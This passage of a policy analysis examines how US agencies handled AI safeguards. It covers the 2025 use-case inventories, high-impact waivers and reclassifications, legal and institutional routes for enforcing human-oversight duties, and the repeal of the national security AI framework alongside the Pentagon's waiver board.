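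### The 2025 inventory

Civilian agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classified 445 of them as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, accounted for 215 of the 445. Its high-impact uses include a tool that summarizes clinical data and a voice bot for its call centers.

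GovExec reported that the total had grown by 105% in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported 70%. The figures differ because GovExec compared the new total with an early count of 1,757 uses for 2024, whereas the final count for that year was 2,133.

The inventory excludes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, even at a civilian department, so it leaves out everything the 2024 framework governed. It also includes many uses that don't yet have to meet the minimum practices. Nearly 60% of the uses with known status were pilots or had not been deployed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). M-25-21 exempts small, short pilots if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, and the agency doesn't have to publish that certification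 or report it to OMB.

Brookings also found that the share of uses needing safeguards fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025. Part of the drop came from NASA, which began listing research projects and went from 18 uses to 425, only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the share still fell from about 17% to about 14%.

### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use, waive them or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published its findings in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

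Some agencies had evidently worked on compliance. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance information for its 90 deployed high-impact AI uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, so the required practices no longer applied. The Labor Department told FedScoop that it had paused or ended every noncompliant use.

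Other agencies had gaps in compliance or reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had one deployed high-impact use, which did not yet meet all the requirements. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two high-impact uses.

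The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an updated inventory nor answered the reporters. Homeland Security had been operating through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

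Most inventories did not mention waivers, and a few listed a waiver as an option without using it. The reporters described only one waiver, at the Energy Department. It covered a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department wrote that its Chief AI Officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB.

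Oddly, the department classified the Los Alamos tool as not high-impact. The minimum practices don't apply to such tools, so the best-documented waiver in the civilian record didn't remove a safeguard that the rules required at the time of the inventory. The department may have granted the waiver first and reclassified the tool later, or it may have filled in the form out of caution.

Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks waivers may become more common as agencies refine their procedures. He told FedScoop that they could indicate "how risk management implementation is really going". That makes sense, because an officer who grants a waiver has to name the safeguard the agency isn't following and explain why, which is much more informative than an incomplete inventory entry.

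### Reclassification

At about the same time, the Energy Department reclassified two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact. Both were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The EPA did the same with a system for managing records. The agencies then no longer had to follow the minimum practices for those uses, even without a waiver.

The reclassifications may also have been correct. An office assistant or a records system is rarely a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, and requiring an appeal process for a tool that drafts emails would be silly. Reclassification is a problem only when the AI influences serious decisions.

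Across the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that they presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies explained this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the phrase could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

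Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the high-impact label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including AI that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. Removing the label from that use is much harder to defend than reclassifying Copilot, because a threat that the model ranks low may get less attention.

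M-25-21 made reclassification easier because the Chief AI Officer no longer has to make each determination personally and OMB sees determinations only on request. Agencies must still publish summaries of both waivers and determinations, but OMB's 2025 instructions set a publication deadline only for waivers.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has since encouraged the practice. In August 2026, it told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's explanation that this review and adoption "supply the decision's own justification". OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the guidance was for "overly cautious" agencies that had treated every use of AI in hiring as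 high-impact.

OPM's position is reasonable when an official really checks the evidence and reaches an independent judgment, because the AI is then not making the decision. But the practices that make such checks reliable, such as testing the AI and monitoring it for harm, apply only to high-impact AI. An agency can therefore cite human review to avoid the safeguards that would help the reviewer notice a mistake. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a tool could summarize and recommend candidates, and strongly influence who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices.

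Agencies sometimes disagree with their own auditors about whether an AI use is high-impact. The Small Business Administration listed no high-impact uses in its inventory, but its inspector general found an unlisted pilot that used AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for fraud prevention. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers said it wasn't, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

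### The Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security is the most useful comparison for the 2024 framework because its civilian AI does similar work to some of the AI the framework covered. FedScoop reported that the department used the "determined not high-impact" category heavily in its 2025 inventory. It also found that when the department finally updated the inventory, Customs and Border Protection moved a tool for verifying travelers' identities into that category without giving a justification.

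In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) writes that DHS usually defends its use of AI by saying that a person reviews the output, a defense she calls a fallacy. M-25-21 partly supports her view, because under its rules AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

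In October 2026, Homeland Security also gave its Chief AI Officer a much broader waiver power. The officer can waive any requirement in the department's new AI policy, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). The 2024 framework did not allow this. M-25-21 still applies to the department's civilian AI, so the officer presumably can't use the new power to avoid OMB's conditions.

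### Why civilian waivers are rare

One explanation is that agencies seldom need waivers because the alternatives are less trouble. The evidence is strongest for delay, since OMB granted 206 extensions in 2024 and agencies later received another year. There is also good evidence for incomplete reporting. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards, which suggests that an agency could leave a gap in its entry and keep using the AI. The figure doesn't show that those uses were unsafe, because an agency may have followed a practice without recording it, and some agencies updated their entries around the deadline.

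The evidence for reclassification is weaker. The 110 determinations far outnumber the known waivers, but nobody has shown how many of those uses would otherwise have needed a waiver. Some agencies may have reclassified AI that already met every practice, just to avoid the paperwork. Agencies also kept the label on about 85% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match, which suggests they were not trying to escape the rules wherever possible.

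The rival explanation is that most agencies can meet the practices without much difficulty. The best example is Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the government's high-impact uses. It said it needed no waivers and later told FedScoop that it had complied. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on these safeguards since March 2024, which he called "a pretty decent runway". Many of the practices are also loosely worded, so an agency can often comply by doing the minimum.

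However, a completed form doesn't show how well the agency follows the practice. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs provided less detailed information in 2025 than the year before, which made her less confident in the department's care. Human oversight is also expensive. An IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position might try to argue that human review is an unacceptable impediment to its operations. If such agencies still don't grant waivers, it is probably not because compliance is easy.

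Each explanation is probably true of some agencies. Veterans Affairs seems to have done much of the work, while Homeland Security and Justice relied more on reclassification and missed the deadline for updating their records. The waiver test is another reason, since being late or short of money justifies a waiver only if it threatens critical operations.

In an interview with Federal News Network, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center criticized both waivers and the "principal basis" test as ways for agencies to avoid M-24-10's requirements. Agencies have relied on the test far more than on waivers. Toh was particularly worried that law enforcement agencies would waive safeguards in the name of critical operations, but the Justice Department could avoid those safeguards without a waiver by reclassifying its AI.

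Toh also argued that agencies should never be able to waive the impact assessment. He suggested that in an emergency, an agency could do a short assessment first and a fuller one later. His proposal would have closed a gap in the waiver clause, but it would not have stopped the delays of 2024, when impact assessments were among the practices agencies most often postponed. If a system runs for a year without an assessment, the effect on people is much the same whether the agency has an extension or a waiver.

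### Why classified programs may be different

National security agencies had some reasons to grant more waivers than civilian agencies. They had only six months to prepare for the minimum practices, and they could not ask for an extension. An agency that was late had to stop using the AI, reclassify it, waive the practices or break the rules. Publishing the number of waivers is also less embarrassing than publishing an explanation for them. An intelligence agency or a military command can also claim more easily than a records agency that its operations are critical.

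The need for secrecy probably would not have been another reason for a waiver. Independent reviewers of a classified system need security clearances, and few people may be available, but the framework required an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable". An agency with no suitable reviewer could therefore probably have skipped the evaluation without a waiver.

Agencies could also avoid waivers more easily in classified programs, because they could decide without a written finding that their AI was not high-impact. Nobody outside the government could have compared two years of inventories for these programs, as Brookings did for civilian agencies, or called 28 agencies to ask about missing entries.

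Easier alternatives to waivers probably mattered more. Homeland Security and Justice, the civilian agencies whose work is closest to national security, have relied on reclassification even though the public can see some of what they do. Classified programs had the same incentive and much less scrutiny. If they followed the same pattern, an agency could have truthfully published a count of zero waivers while using AI that nobody adequately oversaw.

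## Who could enforce the oversight duty

An agency broke the 2024 framework's rules if it used high-impact AI without adequate human oversight and without a waiver. In practice, enforcement depended on superiors in the executive branch, who could order the agency to comply without a lawsuit. Courts would almost certainly have refused to enforce the oversight duty directly. Outside overseers, such as inspectors general and congressional committees, could investigate and put pressure on the agency, but most could only recommend changes, not order them.

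A waiver made enforcement harder still. Barron and Rakoff's *In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013) distinguishes between waiving a rule and choosing not to enforce it: "waiver immunizes; nonenforcement merely looks the other way." The paper is about statutes, but the distinction also applies here. If a superior ignored missing oversight, the agency was still breaking the rule, and the next superior could act. But there was no violation if the Chief AI Officer had validly waived the duty, so an enforcer would have had to challenge the waiver itself, for example by showing that the officer never made a written determination.

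### Footnote 2

The second footnote of the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* states that the framework gives nobody a right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government or its staff. That phrase covers both money damages and court orders. A traveler on a watchlist therefore couldn't have relied on the framework to get a court order for human review, and an employee couldn't have used it to have a waiver struck down on the ground that the officer consulted nobody.

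Presidents routinely include such disclaimers in their directives, and this one probably made little difference. Courts have seldom let private parties enforce presidential orders, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Review of Executive Orders*. Only Congress can create a private right to sue, so an order that rests on the President's own constitutional powers can't create one. Even an order that Congress authorized usually doesn't create one unless Congress wanted people to be able to sue. In the 1940s, for example, federal courts dismissed several suits over a 1942 order that gave extra pay to war workers who had to work seven days in a row. Congress had not authorized the order, so the judges held that it was not a law they had jurisdiction to enforce.

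The framework was still mandatory for agencies. A President can give binding instructions to the officials who work for him, whether or not anyone else can sue to enforce them.

### Agencies and their own rules

A plaintiff might instead have argued that an agency must follow its own rules, a principle from the 1954 Supreme Court case *Accardi v. Shaughnessy*. Accardi, who was facing deportation, alleged that the Attorney General had put his name on a list of people to deport before the immigration appeals board considered his case. Regulations required the board to use its own judgment, and the Court held that the Attorney General could not bypass those regulations while they remained in force.

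The *Accardi* rule applies only to regulations meant to protect individuals, according to a commentary on a later immigration case from Casemine, a legal research site. Under a 1970 decision, *American Farm Lines*, agencies can relax "housekeeping" rules that do not give anyone important procedural benefits. In that immigration case, a federal appeals court treated internal memos without the force of law as housekeeping rules.

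*Accardi* fits the framework badly because the framework was a White House policy, not an agency's own regulation. A challenge based on the guidance an agency wrote to carry out the framework would have been stronger. In the insider-threat example, the agency's guidance required an analyst to review each flag. An employee who lost access to her account without that review could have argued that the guidance existed to protect people like her. The agency would have replied that the guidance was an internal instruction, and would probably have pointed to a disclaimer like footnote 2. If the guidance allowed waivers, an agency with a valid waiver would have been following its own rules.

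People can also bring this kind of claim over military and security work. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for a veteran who wanted a better discharge status, because a military board had not followed its own regulations.

The most helpful recent decision for such a plaintiff is the D.C. Circuit's *Paul v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2026). A cargo airline told Ryan Paul, a pilot who was in Vietnam on a personal trip, to take a drug test in Seattle that day. When he said this was impossible, the airline reported that he had refused the test. The FAA accepted the report without checking it, which left him unable to fly until he completed an evaluation program and obtained a new medical certificate. Neither the statutes nor the regulations said whether the FAA had to review the airline's finding. But the judges read an internal FAA handbook as requiring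 a review and held that the agency had acted arbitrarily by skipping it.

An agency that acts on a model's output without reviewing it is in a similar position to the FAA. But the judges admitted that the handbook was "far from unambiguous". They chose the reading that helped Paul because the other reading would have let a private company decide who can fly without any government review, which raised serious constitutional doubts. Those doubts would matter most if a contractor ran the AI and the agency simply accepted the contractor's findings, and much less if the agency ran the model itself.

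### The Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 allows courts to set aside agency actions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's authority or violate the Constitution. National security agencies are not exempt as a group. *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026) points to hundreds of cases involving the Act, on subjects from border security to security clearances.

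Several exceptions could have blocked a challenge to a waiver:

- The President's own actions are outside the statute. A waiver came from a Chief AI Officer, however, so this exception probably didn't apply.
- The statute does not cover "military authority exercised in the field in time of war or in occupied territory". A waiver for a battlefield tool could easily have fallen under this exception.
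- Courts can't review decisions that the law leaves entirely to an agency's discretion.

The statute also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its procedures for making rules and holding hearings, but this doesn't by itself stop a court from reviewing the result. Donohue finds that courts have narrowed the foreign affairs exception over time and become more sympathetic to claims by service members.

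The exception for agency discretion is the hardest to apply. Barron and Rakoff contrast two cases about provisions that let officials depart from ordinary legal requirements. In *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court found that a statute on firing CIA employees gave the Director so much discretion that judges had no standard to apply. In *Dickson v. Secretary of Defense*, the D.C. Circuit found that Congress had not left the decision to grant a different waiver entirely to the agency.

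The 2024 waiver clause fell somewhere between these. It listed grounds for a waiver and required a written determination based on a risk assessment, so a judge could have checked whether those documents existed and addressed the right system. But the officer had to judge whether an impediment was "unacceptable", and few judges would have wanted to overrule an intelligence agency on that.

### Standing and secrecy

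Before a court considers any of these arguments, the plaintiff must show standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling could remedy. Paul showed this easily because the FAA had written to him and he stood to lose his medical certificate for two years.

Someone harmed by national security AI may not know that an agency used AI, let alone that nobody reviewed the output. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance could not sue because they could not show that it was certain to affect them. A person challenging a waiver could have faced the same problem. Causation would also have been hard to prove, since the government could argue that a human reviewer would have agreed with the model.

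If the plaintiff gets past standing, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence that would endanger national security if disclosed, and judges sometimes dismiss the whole case as a result. In April 2024, six months before the framework came out, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey discussed these barriers in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*. They argued that notice matters partly because it helps people get the information they need to challenge a biased or inaccurate decision. In their view, AI makes such challenges harder because outsiders usually don't know what data an agency used to train a model.

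Courts can still review decisions that involve secret information. A group that the State Department designates as a foreign terrorist organization can challenge the designation in court, and judges can examine classified information that the government submits. Donohue notes that Congress wrote this review into the statute in language that echoes the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress could have provided for similar review of AI waivers, but the White House could not have done so in a policy document.

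Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) warns that such deference may encourage agencies to give security reasons for decisions they made on other grounds, and that courts have no clear standard for such cases. But in *Dorcas v. USCIS* (2026), decided on the day Trump repealed the framework, a federal judge found that the immigration agency had used national security as a pretext for several policies.

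### What a person could still sue over

Footnote 2 affected only rights that the framework itself might have created. A person harmed by an unreviewed AI decision could still have challenged it under other laws, and the lack of human review could have been useful evidence.

In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge held that the government's process for challenging placement on the No Fly List violated the Administrative Procedure Act, and the government then changed the process. A person an agency put on a watchlist because of an AI score could have similarly argued that they lacked notice or a fair chance to respond.

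Such a person could also have argued that the decision was arbitrary. Agencies normally have to explain their decisions and connect them to the facts, which would have been hard for an agency that could say only that a model had produced a high score. A waiver would not have helped, because a Chief AI Officer can't waive a statute. Citing White House policy that encouraged the use of AI would not have been enough either. The Regulatory Review explains that courts generally accept presidential influence on an agency's decision, as long as the agency can justify the decision itself.

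The strength of the case would have depended on the plaintiff. The suspended employee in the insider-threat example could have used employment and discrimination law, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have been very reluctant to second-guess decisions about security clearances. A foreigner refused a visa would have faced the doctrine of consular nonreviewability, under which courts usually don't review a consular officer's decision, though in *Al-Shakliah v. Rubio* the judge found that it blocked only part of the plaintiffs' case. Someone injured in a military strike abroad would have had the least chance of a hearing.

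Constitutional claims are the hardest for the government to keep out of court. In *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act didn't allow review of the CIA Director's decision to fire an employee, but it let the employee pursue his constitutional claims.

These lawsuits could have corrected some individual decisions after the harm was done. They would not have forced an agency to assign a human reviewer to the next case unless a judge decided that the Constitution or a statute required one.

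### Superiors in the executive branch

The only direct ways to enforce the duty were an order from the agency head or a complaint from the National Security Adviser to the department head or the President. Both were optional, because the framework did not require anyone to approve, reject or answer a waiver report.

If a superior did nothing, the waiver stayed in force. Under the 2024 civilian rules, an agency that wanted extra time needed OMB's agreement, so if OMB didn't respond, the agency didn't get it. The framework could have done the same by making each waiver lapse after 30 days unless the agency head confirmed it. The officer could still have acted quickly.

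A court could not have filled this gap. Barron and Rakoff write that judges leave ordinary decisions not to enforce a rule to the agency, partly because no agency can pursue every violation. Courts can order an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a specific step, and reading a waiver report critically was not such a step.

Superiors had information beyond the waiver reports. Agencies had to send the National Security Adviser any updates to their high-impact uses and the safeguards for them. The framework also suggested that oversight officials report AI misuse to agency leaders and, where appropriate, to the adviser. A superior who learned that an agency was using AI unlawfully would have had to act, because the framework barred agencies from doing so and a waiver could not lift that ban. But if a bad waiver broke no law, any response depended on whether the superior cared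 enough to act.

There is little public evidence that the White House cared after January 2025. In December 2025, eight months after the minimum practices took effect, Toh, a specialist at the Brennan Center, described the fate of NSM-25 as "uncertain". An agency would have had trouble treating a safeguard as a firm obligation if a specialist couldn't tell whether the policy would last.

### Outside overseers

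The framework gave no outside body a role in approving or reviewing waivers. Existing overseers kept their powers under other laws.

| Overseer | Access to a classified waiver | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Broad, but some agency heads can stop an investigation | Investigate and recommend |
| Government Accountability Office | Good in most departments, weak on intelligence activities | Audit and recommend |
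| Congressional committees | Available to cleared members and staff, but they must know what to ask for | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, cut funding and propose laws |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they see in their jobs | Alert an inspector general or Congress |

Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of departments and agencies, can demand documents, including classified ones, and could have checked whether a waiver was based on a proper risk assessment. They could also have questioned an agency's decision that its AI was not high-impact, as the Small Business Administration's inspector general did with a civilian fraud tool. But they can't revoke a waiver, and the Secretary of Defense and the CIA Director, among others, can stop an investigation to protect national security, although Congress must then receive an explanation.

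Inspectors general have also become less independent. Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including those of the Defense and State Departments. An acting replacement could still have examined AI waivers but had more reason to avoid conflict with the administration.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. It could have compared waivers across several departments, which no single inspector general would normally do. Its main difficulty is with the intelligence agencies, which have long resisted audits of their core work, arguing that the intelligence committees already oversee it. GAO can sue for records in some cases, but not for records about activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It could have gotten a copy of a waiver for a Pentagon logistics model much more easily than one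 for a CIA analysis tool.

Congressional committees had the most power because they could threaten an agency's budget. By law, the intelligence committees must be kept "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and that duty arguably covered a waiver for an important surveillance tool. But the framework itself gave them only the privacy officers' annual reports, which could arrive months late. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers of its autonomous weapons directive to the defense committees.

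Ashley Deeks, a former National Security Council lawyer, wrote in Just Security that AI in national security agencies is a "double black box", because the algorithms are hard to understand and the agencies operate in secret. She argues that officials who work in secret should have to justify their decisions to people "somewhat removed from the fray". The Chief AI Officer's superiors don't fit that description well, since they usually want the same operations to succeed.

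### Whistleblowers

Staff were probably the most likely source of information about a bad waiver. But the framework's whistleblower provision covered only reports to the agency's own oversight officials. It did not create a new way to report to Congress or new penalties for retaliation.

Existing law offered other routes, depending on the employee's job. Most civilian staff could rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of illegality, gross mismanagement and serious dangers to public safety. The Act excludes the intelligence agencies, but their staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees.

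An urgent concern means something like a serious abuse or a violation of law, and excludes differences of opinion about policy. An analyst's complaint that an agency had dropped human review without a waiver might have qualified, but a complaint that a properly signed waiver was reckless probably wouldn't have, because it looks like a policy disagreement. A waiver could therefore have protected a dangerous practice from whistleblower complaints as well as from discipline.

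The route can also fail if a senior official withholds the complaint. In 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld one about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was not an urgent concern. An employee who instead gave a classified waiver to a newspaper could have faced prosecution.

Brianna Rosen, another former National Security Council official, welcomed the whistleblower provisions but told Just Security that they were "hardly a substitute for proper oversight". She objected that intelligence agencies would run the waiver process while "grading" their own homework, and that there was no mandatory external oversight board.

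### The proposal for an independent authority

Patel and Toomey had already proposed such a body in their Just Security article, which called on Congress to either expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board or create a new authority for national security AI. They thought the existing Board was a good model but far too small. In 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the inspector general of Homeland Security. The Board's mandate was also limited to counterterrorism, which could leave out AI used in counterintelligence or to monitor protests.

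The proposed authority would cover every AI system used for national security and review each one, starting when an agency first decides to deploy it. It would have full-time members, its own technical experts and access to classified documents, training data and models. Each agency would have to name a senior official to tell the authority about new and existing systems, so that overseers would know which systems to ask about.

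The authority could recommend that an agency stop using a system whose risks were too high, but it could not order the agency to stop. The agency head would still make the final decision. The proposal's main effect on waivers would have been that an expert from outside the agency read them.

Toh wants Congress to go further and write detailed safeguards into law, with independent scrutiny of how agencies follow them. His complaint about "sweeping discretion" concerns who made the rules as much as the waiver clause. Unlike the framework, a statute would also bind the next President.

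### The case for a controlled exception

There are good reasons to allow waivers. No drafter can foresee every use of AI, and a safeguard that works well for hiring software may be dangerous in a cyber defense system. In an emergency, officials may ignore a rigid rule. In its recommendations on *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, accepts that emergencies can make it impossible or impracticable for businesses to comply with regulations, and that strict adherence may then be undesirable.

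A waiver determination signed by the Chief AI Officer also gives investigators the name of the person to blame, a date and a reason. When an analyst quietly stops reading flags, it may be impossible to find out later who allowed it. This accountability is the best argument for the 2024 clause, and it is a stronger argument than critics usually admit.

But it works only if officials have to use the waiver. The civilian record suggests that they often prefer to reclassify the AI or leave the paperwork unfinished, and neither leaves as clear a trail. The emergency argument is also weaker than it looks, because an officer would have had to finish the risk assessment and the written determination first, which would be hard to do during a cyberattack.

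Barron and Rakoff offer the fullest defense of waivers in general. They focus on "big waiver", the power to set aside the central parts of a law, rather than "little waiver", which deals with unusual cases. They argue that lawmakers can set a detailed standard more confidently if they know an agency can depart from it when circumstances change. Everyone can then judge the departure against that standard.

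The 2024 clause had features of both little and big waivers. Like a little waiver, it applied to one AI application or component at a time and required the officer to find particular harms. But the officer could remove all twelve safeguards, the core of the policy, for that application or component.

For big waivers of statutes, Barron and Rakoff would normally require an agency to explain why departing from the rule serves the law's purposes better than following it. The framework's first ground roughly fits this test, because waiving human review can serve the safeguard's purpose if the review makes people less safe. The operations ground is different because it lets an agency trade some safety for something else. Barron and Rakoff accept that a waiver can serve an additional purpose if the law states it openly, as the framework did, but the framework did not require anyone to show that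 the trade was worthwhile.

Their examples show how a drafter could have written better waiver rules. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 education law, the government could waive many requirements, but not those on civil rights, for up to four years. States had to set measurable goals and show how the waiver would improve teaching, and they could get an extension only if the waiver had been effective. The framework required no goals and no evidence that the first year had gone well.

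An intelligence law they cite is closer to the framework's subject. It lets the Secretary of Defense waive certain rules for commercial activities that provide cover for intelligence work if following the rules would create an unacceptable risk of exposure, but only "to the extent necessary" to prevent that exposure. That limit would have greatly improved the 2024 clause, because an officer would have had to consider a smaller change before ending human review altogether.

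Their example of bad design is the 2005 law on the Mexican border fence. It let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement if the Secretary thought the waiver necessary to build quickly, and it limited lawsuits to constitutional claims. The framework was much more careful, but the public would have seen only a count of AI waivers, whereas the fence waivers had to appear in the Federal Register before they took effect.

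### The 2024 clause against the ACUS recommendations

ACUS wrote its nine recommendations for agencies that excuse businesses and other outside parties from regulations, and it excluded waivers based on powers delegated by the President, so the recommendations never applied to the framework. They are still a useful checklist because they address problems that any waiver can cause, such as favoritism and exceptions that become routine.

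| Recommendation | The 2024 clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consider waivers for those who can achieve the rule's purpose in another way | Required no substitute safeguard | Not met |
| Write rules that don't need routine waivers, and revise them if many similar waivers occur | Flexible safeguards reduced the need, but nobody had to look for patterns across agencies | Partly met |
| Set standards and procedures | Listed grounds and required a written determination, but left key terms undefined | Mostly met |
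| Treat similar cases alike | Each Chief AI Officer decided separately | Not met |
| State how long a waiver lasts | Set a one-year limit, with renewals | Mostly met |
| Consider public comments on the standards | Had no formal comment period, though advocacy groups wrote to the White House | Not met |
| Publish the standards and procedures | The White House published the framework, but agencies could keep their own procedures private | Mostly met |
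| Consider public comments on each waiver | Required consultation only inside the agency | Not met |
| Explain each waiver in writing, and publish the explanation where practicable | Required a written explanation but guaranteed the public only a count | Partly met |

Some of these failures are easy to excuse. An agency can't ask the public to comment on a waiver for a secret surveillance tool, and ACUS allows for confidentiality when it recommends publishing explanations. But taking public comments on the waiver standards would have been practical, since the standards weren't secret and OMB had taken comments on the very similar civilian rules a year earlier.

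The other two failures were unrelated to secrecy. The framework could have required a substitute safeguard whenever one was feasible. It could also have required the National Security Adviser, who already received the reports, to compare waivers and question inconsistent ones, which would have taken a few hours of staff time a month.

An independent authority could also have made these comparisons, even with one officer signing the waiver. But the firings at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board show that a President may be able to disable such a body by removing its members. To prevent this, Congress would have to protect the members from removal, and the courts would have to uphold that protection.

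## The rules since the framework was repealed

President Trump rescinded the 2024 framework on 5 June 2026 and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, but no such policy seems to be public. Agencies that use AI in national security systems now follow a few statutes, their own internal rules, and a presidential memorandum whose duties are more general than the framework's.

### The framework's standing from January 2025

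NSM-25 remained in effect after the revocation of Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as did the first set of civilian rules, which had come from that order.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing senior aides to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and identify anything that stood in the way of his AI policy. That review arguably covered NSM-25, because the revoked order had required the memorandum. The White House seems to have announced no decision about NSM-25 until June 2026.

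The minimum practices took effect under a President who had neither endorsed nor canceled them. The CIA's privacy office was still working on the framework in 2025, but OMB left it out of a list of national security AI policies. In December 2025, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center thought its fate was uncertain. The best reading is that the framework bound agencies until 5 June 2026, but that an official who ignored it ran little risk.

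Trump repealed the framework in section 3(f) of NSPM-11. The repeal took effect immediately, but officials had three months to write new governance rules. For at least part of that time, no government-wide minimum practices applied to AI in national security systems.

### The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board

Five months before the repeal, the Pentagon created a waiver power of its own. The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January in which Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". Lopez reported that Hegseth described what seems to be the same body as a "barrier removal SWAT team" that could take disputes to the deputy secretary.

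The power therefore belongs to a board under the Under Secretary. The Chief Digital and AI Officer has also been part of the Under Secretary's branch since August 2025. Hegseth did not say who would sit on the board or how it would make decisions.

Until 5 June 2026, the board could probably waive only rules that the department itself controlled. A literal reading of "non-statutory requirement" covers any rule that does not come from an act of Congress, including the 2024 framework. But a cabinet secretary can't authorize his staff to set aside a President's directive, and the framework allowed only Chief AI Officers to waive its safeguards.

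Hegseth's list of "blockers" covered data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, but did not mention human oversight. Testing was also one of the framework's minimum practices, so the two waiver powers overlapped. If the board had waived the Pentagon's own testing procedure in February 2026 for a model that picks out possible targets, the framework would still have required realistic testing unless the Chief AI Officer waived that too. But a team under pressure to move fast could easily have thought that one waiver was enough.

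The repeal removed this obstacle. If a Pentagon policy now requires an analyst to review each of an AI system's outputs, the board can probably waive the policy unless a statute or presidential directive also requires the review. The strategy sets no grounds or time limit for a waiver. It also doesn't require a risk assessment, a written determination or a report to anyone outside the department.

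Hegseth was stricter with officials who delay AI projects. An office that denies the Chief Digital and AI Officer's request for data must justify the denial to the Under Secretary within seven days.

A reasonable case for the board is that some of the barriers on Hegseth's list, such as slow hiring, have little to do with safety, and someone has to be able to remove them. Commercial models also improve so quickly that a long approval process can leave troops with outdated software. But the board's power to remove barriers also covers testing, and Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a bigger risk for the department than "imperfect alignment".

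Two other instructions put pressure on the minimum practices while they were still mandatory. The Chief Digital and AI Officer had to arrange for the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which left little time to test a new model in every high-impact use. The officer also had to bring all the department's existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, probably including the minimum-practices guidance that the Pentagon had begun to write in 2024.

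No list of the board's waivers seems to be public.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House organized the policy in NSPM-11 under four headings: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance, and accountability. The last two contain what remains of the human-oversight duty.

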